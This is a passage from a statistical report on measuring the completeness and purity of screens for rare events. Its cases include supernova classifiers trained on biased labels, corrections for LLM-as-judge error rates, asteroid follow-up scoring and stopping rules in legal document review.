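### Getting more out of biased labels

STACCATO is a method for training a better classifier from the same labels. Revsbech and colleagues calculate a propensity score for each object from its brightness and redshift, use the scores to sort the objects into five equal groups, and train a separate classifier for each group. The faint groups have hardly any labelled objects, so the method borrows some from neighbouring groups and makes synthetic ones. It fits a Gaussian process to each light curve, which gives a smooth curve and the uncertainty around it, and draws up to ten alternative curves that fit the measurements.

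The table lists the groups in order, from the objects most likely to have a label to those least likely. The AUC columns show how well the scores rank Type Ia supernovae above other objects.

| Group | Labelled objects | Type Ia among labelled | Type Ia among unlabelled | AUC, biased labels | AUC, STACCATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 947 | 69% | 49% | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| 2 | 245 | 74% | 36% | 0.988 | 0.989 |
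| 3 | 17 | 71% | 22% | 0.926 | 0.968 |
| 4 | 6 | 100% | 10% | 0.791 | 0.919 |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 0.636 | 0.842 |

STACCATO raised the AUC over all groups from 0.919 to 0.961. Labelling a random sample of objects gave 0.977, so STACCATO recovered roughly 70 percent of the AUC lost to the bias. All of the gain came from the three faint groups, which have 25 labelled objects between them. In group 5, borrowing labels without adding synthetic curves gave an AUC of only 0.709.

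Revsbech and colleagues decided how many synthetic curves each group should get by using the true types of 1,500 supposedly unlabelled objects per group, or 7,500 in all. Nobody would have those labels in practice, and anyone who did could train on them directly, since 1,200 random labels were enough to reach 0.977. Revsbech and colleagues report that the method still beats the original training set without this tuning.

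Group 5 is the part of the challenge most like a rare-event screen. In that group, five of the 20 objects that STACCATO rated most likely to be Type Ia were Type Ia, while the classifier trained on the biased labels had one Type Ia in its top 200. A purity of 25 percent is a large improvement at a prevalence of about 3 percent, but with only 20 objects the Clopper-Pearson interval is 9 to 49 percent.

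Autenrieth and colleagues tested Stratified Learning on a corrected version of the challenge data. Type Ia supernovae make up 51 percent of the 1,102 labelled objects and 23 percent of the 20,216 unlabelled ones. Unlike STACCATO, their method doesn't use synthetic curves or hidden labels.

| Method (corrected data) | AUC |
|---|---|
| Biased labels, no adjustment | 0.902 |
| Best of the importance-weighting methods | 0.924 |
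| STACCATO | 0.94 |
| Stratified Learning | 0.958 |
| Random labels | 0.972 |

Stratified Learning closed about 80 percent of the gap, and importance weighting about 30 percent. One form of weighting, applied only when choosing the classifier's settings, slightly lowered the AUC in two of its three versions.

The choice of features for the propensity score made a big difference. STACCATO used two, brightness and redshift, while Stratified Learning used 102, most of them describing the shapes of the light curves. With two features, 82 percent of the labelled objects in the second stratum were Type Ia, compared with 24 percent of the unlabelled ones. With 102, the shares were 23 and 22 percent.

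An analyst without the hidden labels can look for this kind of mismatch by comparing the share of *predicted* Type Ia among labelled and unlabelled objects in each stratum. In the first two strata, this check detected the mismatch in the two-feature version and found no significant mismatch in the other version. The predicted counts among labelled objects equal the true counts exactly, which suggests that the classifier had already seen those labels. The other three strata had too few labelled objects for the check to be very informative.

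Those three strata matter a great deal for counting events. The published counts can be used to test the stratified estimator described earlier, which applies the Type Ia share among the labelled objects in each stratum to the unlabelled ones.

| Strata | Labelled objects | Unlabelled objects | Estimated Type Ia | True Type Ia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 958 | 3,306 | 1,788 | 1,790 |
| 2 | 120 | 4,144 | 967 | 927 |
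| 3 to 5 | 24 | 12,766 | 6,383 | 1,812 |
| Total | 1,102 | 20,216 | 9,138 | 4,529 |

The estimate is nearly perfect in the first two strata. But in the others, 24 labelled objects represent 12,766 unlabelled ones, and the estimated total is twice the true value, not much better than the 10,236 obtained by ignoring the strata. Pooling strata 2 to 5, as Autenrieth and colleagues did to train their classifier, gives about 6,500.

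The method ranks objects almost as well as a classifier trained on labels from a random sample, but a count based on the method's labels and strata is badly wrong. AUC does not reveal this error because it depends only on the order of the scores. Labeling a hundred randomly chosen objects from strata 3 to 5 would fix most of the problem, since it would give an estimate of the number of Type Ia supernovae there with a standard error of about 450.

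### Planted events and mock catalogues

An operator can also plant known events in a real survey. Astronomers add artificial supernovae to real images, run their usual software, and count how many it finds. A chatbot operator could do the same with staff-written conversations.

Planting gets around the main difficulty in estimating completeness, because the operator no longer has to search for rare events. If the screen in the running example flags 320 of 400 planted events, its completeness on them is between about 76 and 84 percent. A random audit of the unflagged pool needed about 125,000 checks for a slightly wider interval. An audit of the flagged pool then supplies the number of real events found, F, and

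all events = F/c = 800/0.8 = 1,000.

If staff mix planted events into the audit without telling the auditor, the share that the auditor overlooks estimates the auditor's miss rate. Planted events do not measure purity, which depends on how often real non-events set off the screen.

The planted events also have to come in the right proportions, or the operator has to correct for them. Suppose the screen finds 95 percent of bright events and 65 percent of faint ones, and the real events are half bright and half faint. If 80 percent of the planted events are bright, the screen will find 89 percent of them, although its true completeness is 80 percent. The operator can repair this by applying the planted rates to each group of flagged events separately. The 800 flagged events consist of 475 bright and 325 faint ones, so

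475/0.95 + 325/0.65 = 500 + 500 = 1,000.

This works for any feature that the operator thought to vary, as long as the screen finds some events of every kind.

Planting events can't show how well the screen finds a kind of event that nobody planted. In the earlier example of concept shift, a new kind of event cut completeness to 57 percent, but planted events of the old kind would still give an estimate of 80 percent. Planting thousands more would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. This mistake is likely in practice because the easiest events to copy are those the screen has already found.

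Planted events also test only the stages after the point where they are added. Artificial supernovae added to a catalogue of detections can't show how many real ones the survey missed in its images.

A mock catalogue simulates the whole population, including non-events, so it can give purity as well as completeness. The challenge data and Essick and Farah's simulated stars with possible dark companions are both mock catalogues. The results depend on how realistic the simulated non-events are. Kessler and colleagues generated everything other than Type Ia supernovae from 41 templates taken from supernovae with spectra. Their mock contaminants therefore probably vary less than real ones, and the templates over-represent objects bright enough to study.

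Simulations can also be wrong. In the original challenge data, some Type Ia supernovae were too bright, and a second mistake made all supernovae of other types too dim by a factor that grew with redshift. Both errors made Type Ia supernovae easier to distinguish from the others. Revsbech and colleagues compare published results using the challenge's figure of merit, which multiplies completeness by a version of purity that counts each false positive three times. A method by Newling and colleagues scored 0.39 with biased labels on the original data and 0.15 on the corrected data. The AUC of Stratified Learning fell from 0.977 to 0.958.

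### Simulated judges

Researchers have tested language-model judges in much the same way, mostly to estimate the share of a model's answers that are correct. Here, a correct answer corresponds to an event. The judge's completeness c is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate f is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with c at 90 percent and f at 30 percent. They tried true rates from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5 points, with 10,000 simulated studies at each rate. Each study had 1,000 answers with only the judge's verdict and 200 that also had human labels. Half of those 200 answers were correct.

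The raw rate, the share of answers the judge accepts, averages 0.3 + 0.6p when the true rate is p. This average is 30 percent when every answer is wrong and 90 percent when every answer is right, and it equals the true rate only when that rate is 75 percent. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except when it was near 75 percent. The Rogan-Gladen intervals, with a small adjustment for sample size, had coverage close to 95 percent at every true rate.

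They also ran the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. They estimated each model's win rate, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as calibration labels. Over 100 random splits, coverage for the six models ranged from 95 to 99 percent, and the average interval width ranged from 18 to 27 points.

Chen and colleagues compared Rogan-Gladen with prediction-powered inference. They simulated 2,000 answers at true rates from 10 to 90 percent, with judges that were right 60 to 80 percent of the time on each class and human labels for a random 20, 100 or 200 answers. The worst judge gave a raw rate of 42 percent when the true rate was 10 percent. All the corrected methods had coverage near or above the intended 90 percent, but with the worst judge, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those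 from PPI++, the version of prediction-powered inference that scales the judge's contribution. PPI++ intervals were also typically 35 to 55 percent narrower than those from the unscaled version. With only 20 labels, Rogan-Gladen was also noticeably biased.

Their real data were 414 to 494 human votes on each of three pairs of models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and a tenth of the votes were used as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the coverage of the raw rate ranged from zero to nearly perfect, depending on whether the judge's two kinds of error happened to cancel.

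| Method | Average width of 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points | Near 90% |
| Unscaled prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 points | Slightly above 90% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 points | 100% |

An interval 96 points wide covers nearly every possible win rate, so its perfect coverage is uninformative. Lee and colleagues got much narrower Rogan-Gladen intervals from the same website, perhaps because their judge was better. In three of Chen and colleagues' six cases, c exceeded f by only 14 points, and the interval widens as that difference shrinks.

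Even with PPI++, the judges seem to have added nothing. By the ordinary binomial formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide.

Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for Rogan-Gladen. They compared using a fixed number of human labels to correct a judge with using them to estimate the rate directly. On Chatbot Arena votes, none of the seven judges they tried did better than direct labelling, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did better than direct labelling.

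Chen and colleagues always drew their labels at random from the answers under study, which favours PPI++, and they leave label shift to future work. Lee and colleagues simulated label shift, with a true rate of 50 percent in the new data and between 25 and 75 percent in the labelled data. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased, whereas unscaled prediction-powered inference would be off by up to 10 points in either direction for the judge in their main simulation. But they kept the judge's error rates the same in both datasets, an assumption that Rogan-Gladen depends on.

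### Reusing the labels for another model

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* examines what happens when that assumption fails. Human labels are expensive, so a company that has measured its judge's error rates on one model's answers may want to reuse them for the next model. The correction will then be wrong if the judge is less accurate on one model's answers than on the other's.

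Write c and f for the rates measured on the first model, and c′ and f′ for the true rates on the second. If the second model has a true rate p, the Rogan-Gladen estimate for it is off by

[(c′ − c)p + (f′ − f)(1 − p)]/(c − f).

The paper calls the denominator J, after the statistician Youden. A weak judge has a small J, which magnifies any difference between the models.

In its simulations, two models differed in accuracy by 5 points, and the judge's J was 0.3 on the first model. The bias of the shared correction grew steadily as J on the second model rose. When it reached 0.6, the corrected comparison was more biased and had lower coverage than the raw one. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed close to its intended coverage.

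A test on real answers gave worse results. The paper compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a question benchmark with an answer key, and uses Mistral Large as one of two judges. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points for that judge, with 95 percent intervals.

| Estimate | Mathematics (true lead: 0.3) | Biology (true lead: 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
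| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, with Mistral Large as judge, the shared correction turned a small lead for Gemma into a 33-point deficit, with an interval far from the true value. With Gemma 4 31B as judge, the deficit was 21.8 points. Mistral Large's J values, 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, were a clear warning. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but tripled the size of its lead. Three of the four PPI++ intervals for biology (two judges, each with a smaller and a larger set of labels) missed the true value.

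The mathematics result is more worrying in some ways. J was moderate for both models, and the interval for the difference between them included zero, so a careful analyst could have judged it safe to share the labels. But the shared correction still gave the wrong model a significant lead, and its estimate was further from the truth than the raw comparison.

PPI++ has the same problem if it also has to share labels. The paper shows that removing the bias would then require a scaling factor of 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

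For rare events, the difference in false-positive rates causes most of the error. In the earlier example, with 100 events in a million, an error of 0.01 percentage points in f more than doubled the estimate. So with shared labels, one of two equally safe models could look more than twice as unsafe as the other because the judge wrongly flags one more of its safe replies in every 10,000.

### A recommender audit with negative rates

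*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) audits real outputs rather than simulated ones, but it shows what these corrections do with few labels. Four language models each recommended films, toys or local businesses to about 300 users per catalogue. An event here is a recommended title that isn't in the catalogue. A language-model judge compared each title with eight similar catalogue entries, and one annotator labelled 201 titles to check the judge.

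For toys, the models' raw rates ranged from 49.3 to 61.0 percent, and the Rogan-Gladen correction widened the range to 44.4–65.4 percent. For films, the raw rates ranged from 0.6 to 2.7 percent, and the correction made three of the four rates negative.

Ravikumar blames having only three labelled films outside the catalogue, far too few to measure how often the judge catches such titles. The published counts suggest that the false-positive rate, f, is at least as much to blame. They imply that the judge wrongly rejected one of 40 labelled films in the catalogue, so f is 2.5 percent. That is higher than three of the four raw rates, and any raw rate below f gives a negative result whatever the judge's completeness. One mistake in 40 is compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from 0.06 to 13 percent.

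The sampling may also have inflated the estimate of f. Ravikumar oversampled titles that an earlier check had rejected, so a simple count of mistakes probably overstates how often the judge rejects a good title. Using the inclusion probabilities to weight the labels would correct this.

F1 was also a poor guide for choosing a judge in the audit. Accepting every title scored 0.78, at least as high as two of the real text-matching rules. Ravikumar instead chose the judge whose overall share of accepted titles was closest to the annotator's. That judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which partly cancelled. This criterion is sensible for the sample's mix of titles, but the errors won't cancel in the same way at a different prevalence.

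An earlier round of labels had to be discarded because the annotator had seen only catalogue entries proposed by the matching rule under test, and so could not find any match the rule had missed. On the catalogue where the rule made the most mistakes, its estimated completeness for titles in the catalogue was exactly 100 percent.

### Down to one event in a thousand

None of these tests comes close to the running example's prevalence of 0.1 percent, let alone the 0.01 percent that OpenAI estimates for messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The faintest supernova group is 3 percent Type Ia. Lee and colleagues tested zero and 5 percent but nothing in between, and Chen and colleagues went no lower than 10 percent. The films in the recommender audit have the closest prevalence, but the correction failed on them.

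The formulas give some idea of what would happen at lower prevalence. At 0.1 percent, the judge in Lee and colleagues' simulation would have a raw rate of 30.06 percent. With their numbers of answers and labels, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 8 percentage points, or 80 times the prevalence. Coverage might well stay near 95 percent, because an interval from zero to 16 percent contains the truth, but the interval would be too wide to be useful. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 percentage points would take nearly 15 million labelled non-events for that judge. With the running example's false-positive rate of 0.12 percent, it would take about 47,000.

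Whether a corrected judge beats direct labelling also depends on its false-positive rate. Under Lee and colleagues' condition, a judge with 80 percent completeness would need a rate below about 0.05 percent, which is half the prevalence.

PPI++ fails in a different way. At this prevalence, 200 random labels contain no events 82 percent of the time. When that happens, the labels can't correlate with the judge's verdicts, so PPI++ gives the judge no weight and returns an estimate of zero with a standard error of zero. The Wald interval has the same defect. The proofs that PPI++ is more precise than Rogan-Gladen assume large samples, and 200 labels with no events are too few to meet that assumption.

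The supernova results do not carry over directly either, because an AUC that gives high purity for common events can give low purity for rare ones. Suppose the scores of events and non-events follow normal curves of equal width. The AUC of 0.958 in Stratified Learning then means a false-positive rate of about 5.5 percent at 80 percent completeness. Purity would be about 81 percent at the challenge's prevalence, but 1.4 percent at one event in a thousand. Even the AUC of 0.972 from random labels would raise the latter only to about 2.5 percent.

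## Deployed screens: telescopes, legal document review and video platforms

Simulated surveys contain only the contaminants their designers thought to include, whereas a deployed screen must handle whatever appears in the sky, a company's files or a website's uploads. The people who follow up its flags also decide, for their own reasons, which items get a reliable label. Records of deployed screens therefore show how real contaminants and follow-up habits affect the estimates. But most true labels are still missing, so every figure below depends on an assumption about the items nobody checked.

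### A supernova survey with bright labels

The SDSS-II Supernova Survey found more than 10,000 candidates during the autumns of 2005 to 2007. Its software compared each candidate's light curve with models of Type Ia supernovae and with eight templates of core-collapse supernovae (explosions of massive stars). The software classified a candidate as Type Ia if the probability of that type was at least 90 percent and the Type Ia model fitted well.

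The candidates with spectra had about three times the signal-to-noise ratio of the others, and the team had prioritized likely Type Ia supernovae. Among confirmed supernovae with good light curves and known redshifts, 344 Type Ia and 6 core-collapse supernovae passed the probability test and a redshift check. Contamination in that group was 6/350, or under 2 percent, but core-collapse supernovae were much rarer there than among all candidates.

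Sako and colleagues estimated the size of this imbalance from a second group, the candidates in galaxies that already had spectra from a separate SDSS galaxy survey with its own selection rules. In that group, 197 candidates had a Type Ia probability of at least 90 percent and 56 had one of at most 10 percent, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. The ratio among the confirmed supernovae was 350 to 11, or 32 to 1. Dividing 32 by 3.5 gives about 9, so they counted each confirmed contaminant nine times:

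purity = T/(T + 9F),

where T is the number of confirmed Type Ia supernovae that the software accepts and F the number of confirmed contaminants. With the best limit on goodness of fit, the efficiency was about 89 percent and the purity about 94 percent. Without redshifts the factor was 4.1, active galactic nuclei became a second contaminant, and the results were 92 and 94 percent. The two versions together picked out 1,070 probable Type Ia supernovae among the candidates without spectra of their own.

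The purity estimate depends on very few contaminants. Sako and colleagues point out that only six passed the selection, and the published efficiency and purity imply that two or three of those also met the final goodness-of-fit limit. If there were two, contamination could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 percent from sampling error alone. They also chose the eight templates from a set of 24 to maximise purity on the same confirmed supernovae, which probably made the purity estimate too high.

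The factor of nine corrects the number of contaminants but assumes that a faint core-collapse supernova is no more likely than a bright one to pass as Type Ia. In the simulated supernova challenge, the false-positive rate rose from about 7 percent on labelled objects to 19 percent on unlabelled ones. The same proportional rise here would increase contamination from 6 to about 15 percent. Sako and colleagues acknowledge that they had only a handful of spectra at the signal-to-noise ratios typical of their unconfirmed candidates, and recommend that future surveys take spectra across the whole range.

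They could partly check those candidates, because the distances of Type Ia supernovae follow a known curve with redshift and contaminants tend to lie off it. The candidates with host-galaxy redshifts showed more scatter around the curve than the confirmed supernovae did. A simulation with about 10 percent contamination produced similar scatter, so the check can't distinguish 6 percent contamination from 10 percent. Some of the nearest candidates without any redshift were so far off the curve that they were most likely core-collapse supernovae.

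### A forecast of purity, and two years of spectra

Type I superluminous supernovae can be up to 100 times as luminous as ordinary supernovae of a similar kind. They make up about 1.5 percent of the transients (objects that appear or brighten suddenly) found by surveys with a fixed brightness limit. *FLEET* (Gomez, Berger and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier designed to find them early enough to take a spectrum. The labelled set contained 1,813 transients, of which 156, or 8.6 percent, were Type I superluminous supernovae.

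Purity measured on that set would be far too high for a real survey. The set had about 0.20 superluminous supernovae for each Type Ia supernova, whereas a survey would find about 0.02. Gomez and colleagues therefore multiplied the number of Type Ia false positives by about ten, and gave every other class of contaminant its own factor:

factor for class i = (N_S/N_i) × (r_i/r_S).

Here N_S and N_i are the numbers of superluminous supernovae and class i objects in the labelled set, and r_S and r_i are their shares of the transients in a survey. This label-shift correction, applied class by class, assumes that the classifier confuses each class with superluminous supernovae as often in the survey as in the labelled set. The paper calls the result "observed purity", although it is a forecast. For transients scoring above 0.5, this purity was about 50 percent, with completeness of 30 to 40 percent.

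*The First Two Years of FLEET* (Gomez, Berger and colleagues, 2022) compares such forecasts with the spectra the team took. The rapid version of the classifier uses the first 20 days of data, and the late-time version uses the first 70.

| Version | Forecast purity | Purity from spectra | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 50% | 84.6% (11 of 13, judging by the percentage) | 55% to 98% |
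| Late-time | 59% | 77.8% (14 of 18) | 52% to 94% |

The spectra suggest that the forecasts were too conservative, but the late-time forecast lies inside its interval and the rapid forecast is only just outside its own. Two of the four late-time false positives were hydrogen-rich superluminous supernovae, which also interested the team.

The comparison also doesn't test the classifier alone, because the astronomers vetted every candidate before requesting a spectrum and did not observe everything that scored above 0.5. The 2022 paper suggests that this may have lowered the measured purity. The 2020 paper argued that manual vetting should raise it by removing obvious mistakes, such as active galaxies with slowly varying light. The 2020 argument is more convincing, since vetting would lower purity only if the astronomers rejected good candidates more readily than bad ones.

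Completeness is much less certain. Astronomers worldwide identified 50 Type I superluminous supernovae in the period, 21 of them through the FLEET programme. Gomez and colleagues left out four high-scoring ones that other groups had classified, then divided the 14 that their own programme had classified with scores of at least 0.5 by the remaining 46. This gave a completeness of 30 percent, against a forecast of 44 percent. The rapid version reached 33 percent, against a forecast of 30 percent. They call these upper limits because the denominator excludes superluminous supernovae that nobody identified.

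That reasoning holds for the share of events the programme found, but not strictly for the share the classifier flagged, because the classifier may have given high scores to some events that nobody observed. It flagged 18 of the 50 known events, or 36 percent, and 4 of the 29 that other groups classified, or 14 percent. The 36 percent is probably too high because the team pursued high-scoring candidates. The 14 percent is probably too low because the team had already classified many of the high-scoring events.

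The number of unidentified events may be large. The 2020 paper gives a rate of about 18,000 reported transients a year. If 1.5 percent of them were superluminous, nearly 600 would have appeared during the 26 months, compared with the 50 that astronomers identified. This estimate is rough because the 1.5 percent comes from surveys of brighter objects.

The team found some of the low-scoring events by accident. FLEET also gives each transient a score for hydrogen-rich superluminous supernovae, and the team observed a few targets because that second score was high. Five of them proved to be Type I, although their Type I scores were 0.11 or less. These events show that the classifier misses some that score far below its threshold, but the team didn't choose the targets at random, so the five can't be used to estimate the total number missed.

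The retrained classifier, FLEET 2.0, uses 4,780 labelled transients. Gomez and colleagues report that the superluminous supernovae FLEET recovered mostly resemble the known population. This is somewhat reassuring about selection effects, although the known population is also subject to them.

### Asteroids that the catalogue removes

A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it within 1.3 astronomical units of the Sun (one unit is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun). Surveys first detect such an object as a tracklet, a few positions measured on one night. A tracklet shows how fast the object moves across the sky but not how far away it is. The program digest2 tries possible distances and orbits and gives the tracklet a score from 0 to 100. The Minor Planet Center normally posts candidates that score at least 65 on its Confirmation Page, and astronomers around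 the world make further observations to determine their orbits.

Singh, Jurić and Ivezić (2026), in *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects*, used the page's archive for a test with real candidates. They drew 500 objects at random from 13,471 that had appeared on the page between 2019 and 2021 and later received a designation. Of the 499 with usable data, 305 were near-Earth objects. When they ran digest2 again on the original tracklets, 300 near-Earth objects and 140 others scored at least 65. Contamination was therefore 31.8 percent and completeness 98.4 percent.

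The completeness figure is nearly circular, because every object in the sample had reached the page by receiving a high score from digest2. The five misses scored lower only in the second run, which used reconstructed tracklets. A near-Earth object that scored 40 on discovery would not have entered the sample.

Purity is also somewhat uncertain, because about 15 percent of the archive's postings never received a designation. Either follow-up failed or the detection was spurious. Of the designated objects in the sample, 61 percent were near-Earth objects. The purity of the whole list would therefore be between about 52 percent, if none of the undesignated postings were near-Earth objects, and about 67 percent, if all of them were. Singh and colleagues note that fast, nearby objects are the easiest to lose.

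They expect contamination to be higher at the depth of the Rubin Observatory. In a simulation of undiscovered objects down to magnitude 24, roughly Rubin's limit, digest2 had 51.6 percent contamination at 93.7 percent completeness. Of its 287 false positives, 213 never come closer to the Sun than 4.5 astronomical units. A slow tracklet from such a distant object also fits some nearby orbits, and digest2 gives those orbits too much weight. On the real list, only four of the 140 false positives were that distant.

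To explain the difference, Singh and colleagues limited the simulation to objects about as bright as those on the list. Contamination stayed high, at 54.2 percent. They then removed the distant objects bright enough to be in existing catalogues, and contamination fell to 33.9 percent at 98.1 percent completeness, close to the real figures. Observers recognise known objects and remove them before they submit candidates, which has kept the list's contamination down. They can't do this for most of the faint objects that Rubin will detect, because nobody has catalogued them yet.

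They also ran digest2 on real Rubin data, using objects with known orbits. The table calculates contamination and completeness from their counts.

| Sample | Near-Earth objects | Flagged near-Earth objects | Other flagged objects | Contamination | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation Page | 305 | 300 | 140 | 32% | 98% |
| Simulation to Rubin's depth | 287 | 269 | 287 | 52% | 94% |
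| Rubin alerts, known objects | 81 | 57 | 69 | 55% | 70% |
| Rubin alerts, matched to known orbits later | 22 | 20 | 29 | 59% | 91% |
| Rubin preview data, known objects | 393 | 299 | 622 | 68% | 76% |

Digest2 had not been used to select the Rubin samples, and its completeness on the two larger ones fell to between 70 and 76 percent. Part of the drop may be because catalogues contain many slow near-Earth objects that look like ordinary asteroids on a single night. Future contamination will probably be higher than in these samples, because they lack the faint, uncatalogued objects.

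The level of contamination among Rubin's near-Earth object candidates is uncertain. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which Rubin would submit about 129 candidates a night in its first year and only 8.3 percent would be near-Earth objects, or about 92 percent contamination. Their own simulation gives 52 percent. Both used models of populations that astronomers have barely observed. Even among the brightest distant objects, the catalogue holds only 14 to 30 percent of the number that Singh and colleagues' model predicts. If the model has too many distant objects, it also produces too many false positives.

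The proposed replacement, pneo, calculates the probability that each tracklet is a near-Earth object. On the Confirmation Page sample, it reduced contamination to 22.1 percent at the same completeness. Summing its probabilities also estimates the number of events without an audit. The total was 312 for that sample, against a true count of 305, but 69 for known objects in the Rubin alerts, against a true count of 81. Errors in individual scores can cancel out in the sum, so a correct total is weaker evidence than a check of those scores.

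### Elusion tests and the number 2,399

A party to a lawsuit may have to find the relevant documents among millions. In technology-assisted review, software ranks the documents, lawyers read a batch from the top, and the software learns from their decisions before choosing the next batch. The documents the lawyers read before they stop are the flagged pool.

An elusion test draws a random sample from the unread documents. If very few are relevant, the lawyers conclude that they can stop. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* traces the usual sample size, 2,399, to a requirement of 95 percent confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points. The standard formula assumes the worst case, in which half the documents are relevant:

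n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5/0.02² = 2,401.

A small correction for finite collections reduces this to 2,399 when there are between about two and four million documents.

A margin of 2 points is far too wide when relevant documents are rare. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 10,000 relevant ones. The lawyers read 20,000 documents, find 5,000 relevant ones and stop. The 980,000 unread documents contain the other 5,000, so elusion is 0.5 percent and completeness is 50 percent. A margin of 2 points on elusion corresponds to 19,600 documents, nearly twice the number of relevant documents in the whole collection. Even if the lawyers had found nothing, elusion would be only about 1 percent.

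The sample contains more information than the nominal margin implies. It would include about 12 relevant documents, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for elusion would run from about 0.26 to 0.87 percent. With 5,000 relevant documents already found, completeness would be between about 37 and 66 percent. The lawyers would see that they had missed many relevant documents only if they did this calculation. A report that 99.5 percent of the discarded documents were irrelevant would be true but would not show how many relevant ones were missed.

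According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules*, estimating completeness with a margin of 5 points requires a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents. That means labelling about 38,500 documents at a prevalence of 1 percent, or 385,000 at the running example's prevalence of 0.1 percent.

Many reviews therefore use stopping rules that need no random sample. One rule ends the review when the lawyers have read 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each relevant document found. This is equivalent to stopping after 2,399 irrelevant documents plus one for every five relevant ones, and neither number measures how many relevant documents remain unread. The knee method, designed for a target of 70 percent completeness, looks for a sharp drop in the rate at which new relevant documents appear. The drop shows that the current ranking has stopped producing relevant documents. If a group of relevant documents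 uses vocabulary that the software hasn't learned, the drop will come before any of that group has been read.

*Heuristic Stopping Rules* proposes adding up the software's predicted probabilities instead. It estimates completeness by dividing the total for the documents already read by the total for all documents. This worked better than using the known count of relevant documents in the numerator, because errors in the probabilities can partly cancel when both totals use them. The paper reports that rules based on this estimate were accurate over a range of targets and reduced costs substantially. The rules still depend on the probabilities being right for unread documents, and there is no random sample to correct them.

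### Stopping at the first good result

A random sample can also mislead if the lawyers keep checking it and stop as soon as the result is good enough. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, analyse a common version in which the lawyers label a random sample before the review starts. After each batch, they calculate what share of the sample's relevant documents the review has reached, and they stop the first time that share meets the target.

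Suppose the sample contains 10 relevant documents and the target is 80 percent, so the review stops when it finds the eighth. If all the relevant documents in the collection are listed in the order the review would find them, the 10 sampled ones divide the list into 11 stretches of equal average length. The eighth is therefore, on average, 8/11 of the way through the list. This makes average completeness 73 percent, although the estimate when the review stops is always 80 percent. Errors in the two directions don't balance because an overestimate can end the review early, while an underestimate leads the lawyers to read another batch and check again.

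With 100 relevant documents in the sample, the average rises to 80/101, or 79.2 percent. The bias is then small, but many individual reviews still fall short of the target.

Lewis and colleagues avoid the bias by treating the stopping point as the quantity to estimate. Their first rule estimates the position in the review at which completeness reaches the target. It needs at most one more relevant document than the usual rule, and in the example it stops at the ninth instead of the eighth. Their second rule adds a confidence level. A review that stops at document j of the r relevant ones in the sample misses a target t only if at least j of them lie in the first fraction t of the list. For a large collection, that chance is

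P(B ≥ j), where B is binomial with r trials and probability t.

The lawyers choose the smallest j for which this is at most 5 percent. Because they fix j before the review starts, they can check progress as often as they like without affecting the guarantee.

| Rule, for a target of 80% | Relevant documents in the sample | Stops at | Average completeness | Chance of missing the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
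| First estimate to reach the target | 10 | 8th | 73% | 68% |
| Estimated position | 10 | 9th | 82% | 38% |
| 95% confidence | 14 | 14th | 93% | 4% |
| 95% confidence | 100 | 87th | 86% | 5% |

An older rule, the target method, stops the review once it has found all ten relevant documents in a random sample. This method guarantees 70 percent completeness with about 97 percent confidence, and Lewis and colleagues show that it is a special case of their second rule.

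Small samples make reviews longer. In the table, the sample with 14 relevant documents leads to an average completeness of 93 percent, well above the target, and the last relevant documents are usually the most expensive to find. At a prevalence of 1 percent, getting 100 relevant documents instead of 14 means labelling about 10,000 random documents instead of 1,400, but Lewis and colleagues find that the larger sample nearly always lowers the total cost of the review. Courts have also sanctioned parties for missing a target.

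Repeating an elusion test also makes it more likely that lawyers will pass it by chance. Suppose 0.5 percent of the discarded documents are relevant, and lawyers test 500 fresh ones each week, stopping when a sample contains no relevant documents. A single test has an 8 percent chance of finding none, but the chance that at least one of ten weekly tests finds none is 57 percent, if elusion stays the same. Lawyers can avoid this by running the test only once, after deciding to stop, or they can divide the permitted error among the tests. With a total error of 5 percent, each of ten tests gets 0.5 percent, and the upper limit on elusion after finding no relevant documents in a sample of n rises from about 3/n to 5.3/n.

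### Counting what several searches missed

Capture-recapture methods, which ecologists developed to count animals, estimate the number of missed documents from the overlap between searches. If most of the animals caught in a second trapping session already have tags from the first, few untagged animals probably remain. In document review, several classifiers take the place of the trapping sessions.

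Suppose k classifiers search the same collection, with f₁ relevant documents found by exactly one classifier and f₂ found by exactly two. Chao's estimator gives

missed documents = ((k − 1)/k) × f₁²/(2f₂).

Apart from a small-sample bias, the formula is right on average if the classifiers work independently and every relevant document is equally easy to find. When some documents are harder to find than others, its estimate tends to be too low, so ecologists treat it as a lower bound.

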